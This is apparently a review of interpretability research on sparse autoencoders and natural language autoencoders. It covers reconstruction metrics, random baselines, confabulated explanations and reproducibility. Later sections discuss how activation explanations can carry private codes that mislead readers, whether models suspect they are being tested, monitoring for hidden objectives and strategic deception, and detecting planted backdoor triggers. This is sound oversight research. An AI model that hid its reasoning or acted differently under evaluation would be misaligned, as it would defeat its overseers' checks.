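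The right dictionary and strengths would reach 100%, so 71% is not very good reconstruction, and this experiment does not show near-perfect reconstruction with wrong features. But a researcher working on a real model doesn't know what the right dictionary would score, and so can't tell that 71% is poor. Higher scores also didn't show that an SAE had found the true features. On the more structured data of SynthSAEBench, a TopK SAE, a BatchTopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE all explained 89–90% of the variance, but the average similarity between each true feature and its closest learned direction was 0.64 for TopK, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.50 for JumpReLU. The TopK SAE used 20 latents per activation and the other two used 100.

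### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, researchers judge SAEs by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE can do on these measures when it is prevented from learning some of its parts. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder.** The dictionary directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder.** The directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
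- **Frozen Encoder.** The encoder's directions are random and fixed, so chance largely determines which inputs activate each latent. The thresholds and the dictionary learn.

They trained these and ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
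|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how accurately the best one or five latents identify a concept, such as the language of a text. Chance accuracy is 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts.

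To test whether the latents were interpretable, one language model described each of 200 latents based on the texts that activated it most. A second language model then used the description to guess which of 100 new texts would activate the latent. The guesses were right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Even with the Frozen Encoder, the guesses were right more than 70% of the time for about 30% of latents, and some latents had abstract descriptions, such as words for kindness and positive traits.

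Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say that the baselines match trained SAEs. Their headline comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, which is the Soft-Frozen Decoder for reconstruction, readability and editing but the Frozen Decoder for probing. Across both language models, two SAE designs and all the baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The results support the narrower claim that an SAE can get most of the way to a normal score without learning a dictionary freely, so a normal score is weak evidence that an SAE's dictionary is right.

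The strongest baseline is also less random than its name suggests. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But a soft-frozen direction that moves as far as the rule permits can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to its starting point. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a direction has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with any given feature, but 0.6 may be enough to be useful.

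They repeated the experiment with tighter limits. At a limit of 0.95, which cuts the attainable similarity to about 0.3, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. This answers part of the objection. With the dictionary completely frozen, the editing score dropped to 0.55.

The editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One baseline on Llama-3-8B failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE of the same design scored 0.527, so on that model there was little difference in editing score between a working SAE and a broken one.

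The readability scores have a different weakness. They average over latents chosen at random, so a rarely used latent counts as much as a heavily used one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, instead weighted latents by their share of the total activation. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents with the largest shares were less readable and more redundant than the rest. The ten latents that fired most often made up 7.8% of the total activation in the median SAE and over 30% in some. Since these latents appear in so many explanations, an unweighted average overstates readability.

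### What a random baseline may have in common with the real thing

A defender of SAEs can reply that the baselines do well because they capture real structure. In both frozen-decoder versions the encoder trains freely, so each latent can learn to fire on a coherent set of texts regardless of its decoder direction. For the better version, Korznikov and colleagues also drew the random directions to match the overall spread of real activations, which raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57. Part of that version's score therefore reflects structure taken from the network.

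They also cite a 2025 result in which SAEs found features in transformers with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the features cannot be computations learned in training. The features may still be meaningful, however. Any one passage contains only a few of the possible words and topics, and a random network may preserve much of this sparse structure in its activations. A latent that fires on the word "short" would then describe the text correctly.

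This defense helps when studying the text, but not much when studying what the network has learned. A researcher who wants to know how a model detects sarcasm learns little from a latent that would look the same before training. The natural control is to train an SAE on a randomly initialized copy of the model and take seriously only what the trained model's SAE does better.

Korznikov and colleagues consider another defense, that groups of latents capture features even if single latents do not. They reply that when a probe could use five latents, the best baseline was still only 3–8% behind the trained SAE. But in the table above, the gap grows from 0.03 with one latent to 0.05 with five, which is slight evidence for the defense. If the defense is right, it would still count against the usual practice of labelling and editing latents one at a time.

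### Do two SAEs find the same features?

If an SAE finds the network's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by changing only the random seed. The SAEs learned substantially different features, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026).

Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations, with the same number of training steps, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction with 5 million activations was only modestly worse than the reference, and probing scores barely depended on the amount of data. But for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations had a close match in the reference SAE, and only 29% of those learned from 50 million did. Reconstruction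 and probing scores had levelled off while most of the features were still changing.

More data does not guarantee that the dictionaries will converge. Ghosh and colleagues prove that they do under certain conditions, including that the training objective has only one best dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents. They have to assume that this condition holds.

Even two SAEs with the same dictionary and the same accuracy can activate different latents on the same input. For example, a dictionary might contain four vectors arranged like the ribs of an open umbrella, in two opposite pairs. Each pair adds up to the same vector along the handle, so either pair of latents can exactly reconstruct an activation that points in that direction. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that some dictionaries allow this kind of ambiguity for any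 encoder.

They also prove a positive result. Two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same latents if both reconstruct closely enough and meet three further conditions:

1. The directions that appear in any two activations' codes are close to perpendicular when taken together, which rules out the umbrella.
2. The latents occur in enough different combinations.
3. Their strengths vary enough.

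Here accurate reconstruction does count as evidence, because the guarantee tightens as the error shrinks.

To meet these conditions, Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK design by allowing negative strengths, penalizing directions that are far from perpendicular, and replacing the one-step encoder with one that refines its estimate five times. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average similarity between matched directions from separate runs rose from 0.61 for TopK to 0.999 for the full design, and the squared error fell from 0.447 to 0.001.

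TopK had done very well in Korznikov and colleagues' simulation, where all the feature strengths were positive. In this one, about half were negative, which an ordinary TopK latent cannot represent. This suggests that SAEs can recover the true features when their assumptions hold, and that a design's success on one kind of artificial data is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

The results on real activations were the opposite. The table shows results for the four designs on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The last column is the overlap between the sets of latents that two runs activate on the same input, where 1 means identical sets.

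| Design | Squared error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With perpendicularity penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Choosing an SAE by its reconstruction error would have selected the least reproducible design, both here and on DINOv2, an image model. Nelson and colleagues think difficulties in training still hold back the five-step design, rather than a limit on what it can represent. These results don't cast doubt on the theorem, because an error of 0.148 is far from the near-zero error at which its guarantee becomes tight.

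Agreement between runs is a minimum requirement, but as with models of neural recordings, separate runs can make the same mistake, such as absorption. The second condition requires that, for each latent, two activations can share that latent and no other. In the earlier example, any two activations that share b also share a, so the true dictionary fails this condition and the absorbed dictionary meets it. Runs that agree perfectly may therefore all have absorbed the same feature.

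Even when individual latents differ between training runs, a claim about the subspace that contains them may still hold up. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents that change from seed to seed lie within subspaces that recur. For instance, two runs may find the same plane but represent it with different pairs of directions. Ghosh and colleagues read this as an ambiguity in the choice of directions rather than noise, and add that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction. In a toy version, they could recover the true directions inside such a subspace by taking activations that contained only one of the unstable features, subtracting the stable features, and grouping what was left.

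### Statistical guarantees for SAEs

Two proposals give formal guarantees for SAEs. Both are sound in outline, but neither guarantees that the features an SAE finds are the network's own.

Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any label by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested which of the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M help predict whether a film review is positive. The method creates a "knockoff" of each latent, a random variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but carries no extra information about the label. A classifier receives the latents and knockoffs together, and a latent passes if the classifier relies on it more than on its knockoff by a large enough margin. The classifier is equally likely to favor a useless latent or its knockoff, so the number of knockoffs favored by that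 margin gives an estimate of how many latents passed by luck.

With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, 129 latents passed. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious, but failing the test does not show that a latent is either. A latent for French place names could be a real feature of the network but have nothing to do with sentiment, and a latent that does carry information about sentiment may fail because its signal is weak. Passing does not establish much about the network either, since a latent from an SAE with a frozen dictionary could also predict sentiment. The guarantee on false discoveries assumes that the latents are Gaussian, which is a rough approximation for variables that are often zero. The experiment used only one small model and one seed.

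The second proposal certifies an SAE's effect on predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and let the rest of the language model run as usual. They then calculate an upper limit on the original model's average loss by adding four terms:

1. the loss of the model when it runs on the reconstructions, using only latents that appeared in a calibration sample
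2. the average change in loss that the reconstructions cause
3. a penalty for new inputs that need latents missing from the calibration sample
4. a margin for the limited amount of test data.

The certificate is informative if this limit is below the loss of a model that guesses every token with equal probability, which is 16.97 bits per token for Llama-3-8B. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the first three terms alone added up to more than this, so no amount of test data could produce an informative certificate. The certificates for layers 20 to 30 were informative. At layer 30, the model's loss was 5.3 bits with its own activations and 6.2 with the reconstructions. In GPT-2 Small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

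This standard is lenient. Layer 20 passed even though the model's top prediction with the reconstructed activations matched its original prediction only 36% of the time. The failures at early layers are also hard to interpret, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested every SAE with the same TopK rule, whether or not it had been trained with that rule. They say that they certify predictive behavior, not the meaning of features. The dictionaries {a, b} and {a, (a + b)/√2} produce identical reconstructions, so the change in loss this method measures would also be identical.

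### Useful without being unique

SAEs can still be useful. Korznikov et al. describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment on the method. A latent can help researchers find or steer a behavior without being one of the network's basic parts. He et al. used latents from their SAEs to push Qwen3 models towards refusing requests, which required only that the latents have that effect.

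Nelson and colleagues' measurements fit this view. Their four designs differed considerably in how well separate runs agreed, but all scored between 0.906 and 0.909 when probed for known concepts on Pythia-160M. Although any of the four would work for finding a concept, listing the parts of the network's computation, or concluding from an inactive latent that the model is not being deceptive, requires the stronger property, which neither reconstruction nor probing establishes.

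### Perhaps the neurons are readable already

Researchers began training SAEs because individual neurons seemed unreadable. A well-known neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which superposition could explain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence and can study neurons directly.

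Researchers first described the problem in InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than the mix of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

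The essay's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures could be explained by how the neuron had developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

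If this holds up, it removes one of the difficulties with SAEs, because a neuron is part of the network and can't be an artifact of a second model. But its label can still be wrong or incomplete, and the results with frozen SAEs suggest that plausible labels are easy to find. Neurons in a randomly initialized network would also make a useful comparison. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

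Readable neurons would not by themselves refute superposition either. Many SAEs, including those that Korznikov and colleagues tested, work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Even if every neuron inside the layers had a clear function, that would not show how many features the residual stream holds. Conversely, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, points out that neurons can respond to several things without superposition, for example when a network stores its features in perpendicular directions that do not line up with single neurons.

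## When an activation is reconstructed from a sentence, is the sentence true?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids the labelling step that SAEs need because its latent is already English text, but that text can be wrong too. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an announcement for general readers, explains that the developers judge explanations by reconstruction because they do not know what an activation encodes and so cannot check an explanation's accuracy directly.

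### How an NLA learns to write

The encoder of an NLA, called the verbalizer, receives a prompt to explain a vector, with the activation in place of one token (a word or part of a word). It then writes four or five short passages. The readout, called the reconstructor, takes these passages as input and runs only up to the layer the activation came from. A learned affine map then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

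An unmodified copy of the language model cannot put an activation into words, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summaries. Claude saw only the texts, so its summaries are guesses about what the activations contain. After the warm start, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

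Reinforcement learning then raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations, and training makes the ones with the smallest squared error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations. Nothing in this stage compares an explanation with the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the objective does not require readable text, and in early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers did produce garbled text while the FVE rose.

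### Evidence that the explanations carry information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks with known answers, such as classifying the source text. Scores rose during training on all five, though sometimes only slightly, as when classification accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all these tasks, so the results show that the explanations carry information, but not that an NLA reveals anything new.

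Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a harder test in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate when given NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than when given the text. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information that the model encodes but does not report when asked. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an NLA would have less to add for such a model.

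Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the explanations carried hidden signals, like the faint patterns in CycleGAN's maps. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and this drop did not grow during training, so the reconstructor does not depend much on exact wording or order.

The explanations are also somewhat related to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words to mouse words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

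### How much of the text is true?

An explanation can carry useful information even if most of its claims are wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured usefulness and accuracy separately. One language model received only the explanation and answered questions about the source text. Another split the explanation into single claims and checked each against the source.

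For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims in their explanations. Yet a language model given only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

In one of their examples, the source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave three different names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell, all of them wrong. But it correctly conveyed that the passage was giving someone's real name, which is enough to recognize the continuation and probably enough to reconstruct much of the activation.

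Broad claims are more reliable than specific ones. In the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims are more likely to be true when they recur across neighboring tokens. They advise users to look for themes in the explanations and to be skeptical of single facts.

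A claim about an activation can be true even if the source text doesn't support it. For example, if the text ends before the second line of a couplet, nothing in it supports the claim that the couplet will end with "rabbit", but the claim may accurately describe what the model is about to write. The confabulation rates therefore include some claims that are true of the activation. Three conflicting names for one person are harder to explain this way.

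Researchers disagree about whether confabulation grows during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial but roughly flat rate in their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased along with FVE, but so did the usefulness of the explanations. They tested usefulness with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and asked who had lent the book. During training, the explanation of the right text became more helpful than the explanation of the other text, so the verbalizers were learning to convey specifics as well as topics.

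The studies used different target models, training budgets and judges, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Neither study found that confabulation fell as reconstruction improved, though we would expect it to fall if accurate reconstruction required true claims.

### Starting from false summaries

Lek and colleagues discuss a July 2026 experiment that tested, on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, whether the summaries used for the warm start have to be true. The experimenters trained one NLA in the ordinary way. For another, they asked Claude to write summaries that were related to each text but entirely false. A language model then judged how much of each NLA's output was true of the source text.

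| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning brought the NLAs to nearly the same FVE, but their statements still differed in how true they were. Comparing the finished NLAs by FVE would hardly show that one of them had learned from false statements.

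The experimenters propose two explanations. The first is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction's accuracy. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when instructed to make every statement false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art that broke off at the word "wheat", Claude's false summary moved the craft to Portuguese fishing villages but still gave "wheat" as the final word. The activation comes from that final token, so knowing the token helps a great deal in reconstructing the activation.

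There is good evidence that reconstruction depends mostly on the last paragraph of an NLA explanation, which describes the final token. Earlier work had found that removing this paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two has little effect. An NLA trained with a warm start that used only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

The second explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tended to mention Portuguese fishing villages whenever a text was about handicrafts, the reconstructor could learn to treat the villages as a sign of handicrafts. The false claim would then improve the reconstruction.

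In another run, the experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps. An explanation has limited space, and a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation. Training therefore removes text that doesn't help the reconstructor, but it can keep false statements that do.

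The experiment used one small, older model and relatively little training data, and its ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment therefore does not show that a false warm start would do as well on a frontier model. But the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE (0.61) despite being more accurate, which is further evidence against using FVE to compare how truthful two NLAs are.

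### Which claims does the reconstruction depend on?

If the reconstructor depended on each claim being true, changing a claim should damage the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims did more damage on average than removing false ones. Among false claims, removing those related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated ones. The differences were noisy, so they call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

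In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, and measured how far the reconstruction score fell. The original explanations averaged 0.84 on a scale where 0 is the score for a mismatched activation and 1 is perfect.

Most of the specific claims could change without much effect on the score. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

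Dingeto treats the roughly 2% figure as a lower bound because the test often misses real dependence. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the test detected it only 28% of the time. If the test detected specific claims at the same rate, the corrected figure would be about 7–8%, but it may well be less sensitive to specific claims than to topics.

Many of the details may not be in the activation. After correcting for chance, linear probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. A verbalizer cannot recover a name that is missing from the activation, but it has learned to write in a style full of names and quotations, and the reconstruction loss barely penalizes it for inventing a name.

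*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compared how well explanations distinguish activations with how well they distinguish claims. A released NLA's own reconstructor turned each explanation back into an activation, and the explanation whose reconstruction was closer to the original activation won. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of activations from other conversations. Against copies of itself with one claim changed, for example from trademark to copyright, it won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would win 50%.

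The second result comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points, so it is compatible with both guessing and a success rate above 70%. Denamganaï also assumed that the original explanation was true. Given how often NLAs confabulate, some comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no correct answer for the judge to choose. The result is still consistent with Dingeto's audit, in which altering a single claim also made little difference to the reconstruction.

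### Private codes in ordinary words

A reconstruction can also depend heavily on a false claim. Suppose a verbalizer describes stories about merchants who sell either salt or silk. It writes "silk" whenever the activation encodes salt, and "salt" whenever it encodes silk. The reconstructor learns the reversed code, so it reconstructs every activation perfectly from a false description. The digit networks discussed earlier could similarly swap labels and still produce correct sums.

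Dingeto found similar codes in synthetic stories and marketplace descriptions, where the true contents of every activation were known. They appeared in all five standard training runs. In the affected parts of the explanations, the share of wording that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that was true.

Paraphrasing would not expose the merchant code. "The merchant sells silk" could become "silk is what the merchant sells", and the reconstructor would still decode "silk" as salt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing caused small losses, which is evidence against codes in style or word order, but not against the consistent use of a false word. The same applies to Denamganaï's finding that a rewrite harmed reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting an explanation from another conversation.

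Dingeto tests for these codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that has never seen the pair's explanations. If the new reconstructor has learned the normal meaning of "silk", it will rebuild the wrong activation. In the synthetic runs, the share of coded wording that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23% after the swap. True claims still affected it, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse. These results show that standard training can produce private codes, but they do not establish that the released NLAs contain them.

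To fix this, Dingeto trained the language model itself so that simple probes could read chosen content from its activations. In the synthetic setting, new NLAs then described that content correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, which was trained on real text, the share of correct words rose from 0.06 to 0.44, but a probe was still more reliable than the explanation. The method also requires retraining the model and deciding in advance which content matters, so it cannot be used on a finished model or for content that nobody anticipated.

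### Information that squared error cannot reward

Squared error can also fail to reward a true and informative statement. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, which point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The reconstruction must also have length 1, because NLA training ignores the length of activations.

Without an explanation, the reconstructor might guess (1, 0). The squared error is 0 if the activation points right, 4 if it points left, and 2 if it points up or down, for an average of 2. Any other guess of length 1 has the same average. Now suppose the explanation is "horizontal", which correctly rules out up and down. The guess (1, 0) now has an error of 0 or 4 with equal probability, so the average is still 2. The explanation halves the number of possibilities, but the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

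The lowest possible average error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the mean of the activations that remain possible. Here the opposite directions cancel, so μ is zero and the error is 2 with or without the explanation.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. Take the activation (1, 0), multiply it by 0.71, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 to each coordinate. Suppose the noise moves the point straight up to (0.71, 0.71), so the original is equally likely to have pointed right or up. Without an explanation, the best estimate of the original is (0.38, 0.38), which has a squared error of 0.53. With the explanation "horizontal", the best estimate is (0.76, 0), and the error falls to 0.06. The reward combines such errors over many levels of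 noise.

The table compares the two methods on the three open models. Accuracy is the average over 12 tasks in which a language model classifies the source text from the explanation alone.

| Model | Training | Claims without support | Accuracy | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 83.7% | 79.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% | 0.99 |
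| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 77.8% | 84.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 81.3% | 77.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA confabulated less than standard NLAs at about the same accuracy, so useful explanations don't require as much confabulation as standard NLAs produce. But most of Flow-NLA's claims still lacked support. The four-direction example explains why the new reward can favor more informative text, but not why it should discourage false text, since neither reward compares the text with the source. Lek and colleagues treat the drop in confabulation as an experimental finding and caution that other differences between the training runs may have contributed.

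Bazzani and Mossing rewarded truth more directly. For the last 50 steps of training, a language model compared explanations with the source text, rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones. This substantially improved the accuracy of claims that could be checked against the text. The only clear loss was that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts the researchers had injected into the model. When they used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, which makes false claims less likely.

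They also found that explanations could become less useful as reconstruction improved. With further training, explanations became worse at revealing a book's historical period and the technique behind the answer to a maths problem. They suggest this happened because these facts contribute little to the reconstruction, so other information displaced them from the limited space.

### Picking out a state without describing it

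Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a sentence identifies a state, not whether it describes the state correctly. A witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to find the right person, but be wrong about what that person did.

In their example, an explanation makes two claims: that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation, in which case deleting the second would not lower the score. Replacing the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the new claim was true.

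Even two true descriptions can differ in how much they explain. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and represents Texas on the way to answering Austin. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both describe Texas, but only the first indicates how the model arrived at Texas. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the two phrases would in practice lead to somewhat different reconstructions, but they argue that the score would reflect how close each reconstruction was, not how well the phrase explained the computation.

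They interpret the deletion results the same way. Deleting false claims related to the text affected the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, which makes sense if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's subject is to the text's. True claims would then matter most because their subjects are usually closest.

The couplet experiment is the obvious objection, since changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation could change the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words picked out states that affected the output, but reply that the evidence came from running the model with the altered activation, and that the reconstruction score alone would not have provided it.

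### Claims about the text and claims about the model

Denamganaï separates claims about the input, about what the activation itself determines, and about the whole process that produced it. Reading the conversation is enough to check a claim that the user asked about trademarks, but not a claim that the model intends to mislead the user.

Almost all the confabulation rates above are for the first kind of claim. The rate for claims about the model's thinking could be higher or lower, and there is no general way to measure it. Šekrst and Geld point out that Anthropic's advice to confirm an explanation by other means is hardest to follow in the cases that matter most, such as hidden objectives and strategic deception, where in ordinary use there is no record of the truth to check the explanation against.

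The best-studied example is whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the share of transcripts in which the NLA explanations referred to an evaluation. The share was 4% for ordinary coding sessions, and both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, including seven in which Claude Opus 4.6 never mentioned being tested. More realistic prompts tended to lower the share.

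This is good evidence that the explanations track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but weaker evidence of a belief. As Šekrst and Geld note, a state that merely encoded an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes.

Researchers can sometimes check a claim about the process by rerunning the model. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a list of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answers, then a final question in which the square marked a wrong one. When the model answered wrongly, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. They then asked a language model to judge from the NLA explanation whether the square had influenced the answer. Scores on this task did not improve after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. The activations may contain little information about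 what the model would have answered without the square, in which case no explanation of them could supply it.

An explanation can also attribute to the target model knowledge or inferences that came from the verbalizer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about methods that describe activations in words in general. For instance, a verbalizer that receives an activation encoding Dallas might add Texas because it knows where Dallas is, even if the target model had not yet made that inference.

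An unverified explanation can still lead to a discovery. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies, which supported their hypothesis independently of the explanations.

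### Text that the model itself can check

Another approach uses example texts instead of descriptions. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, which they call a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM), to write text that reproduces a given activation. To check an example, they run the original model on it and measure the cosine similarity between the resulting activation and the target. Because the original model stays fixed, it cannot learn to decode a private code in the text, as a reconstructor can.

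On activations from Qwen3.6-27B, a single MAEM text reached an average similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. NLA texts reached 0.64 to 0.74, and the best passages from a collection of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. This comparison favors the MAEM because it is trained on this measure, while an NLA is trained to produce text that helps its reconstructor.

The two methods were about equally useful for identifying the concept behind a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior. On one set of vectors, a language model chose the right concept from ten options 95.8% of the time with MAEM texts and 92.8% with NLA texts. On another set, it did so 83.7% of the time with MAEM texts and 85.7% with NLA texts. The NLA did better on two of three tests of identifying concepts that the model represented internally but had not written.

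An example does not describe the activation, so the reader still has to infer what the activation represents. If a story about a sick dog at the vet reproduces an activation, the activation might represent dogs, illness or appointments. Several examples can narrow this down, but the reader's label can still be as wrong as an SAE feature's label.

A MAEM also cannot write examples for everything a direction responds to. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small add-ons that made a model produce a set phrase after a secret trigger, then gave the MAEM the direction that detected the trigger. The trigger appeared in 69% of the MAEM's texts when it was a word such as "Norway" or "violin", but in none when it was a three-digit code.

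## Can intervening on a latent show that it is faithful?

Reconstruction accuracy depends on a latent only through the model's output. Researchers can test the latent directly by training a probe to read a property from it, or by changing it and checking whether the network behaves as their interpretation predicts. Both tests add evidence that reconstruction cannot provide, but a wrong interpretation can pass either one.

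### Readable but unused

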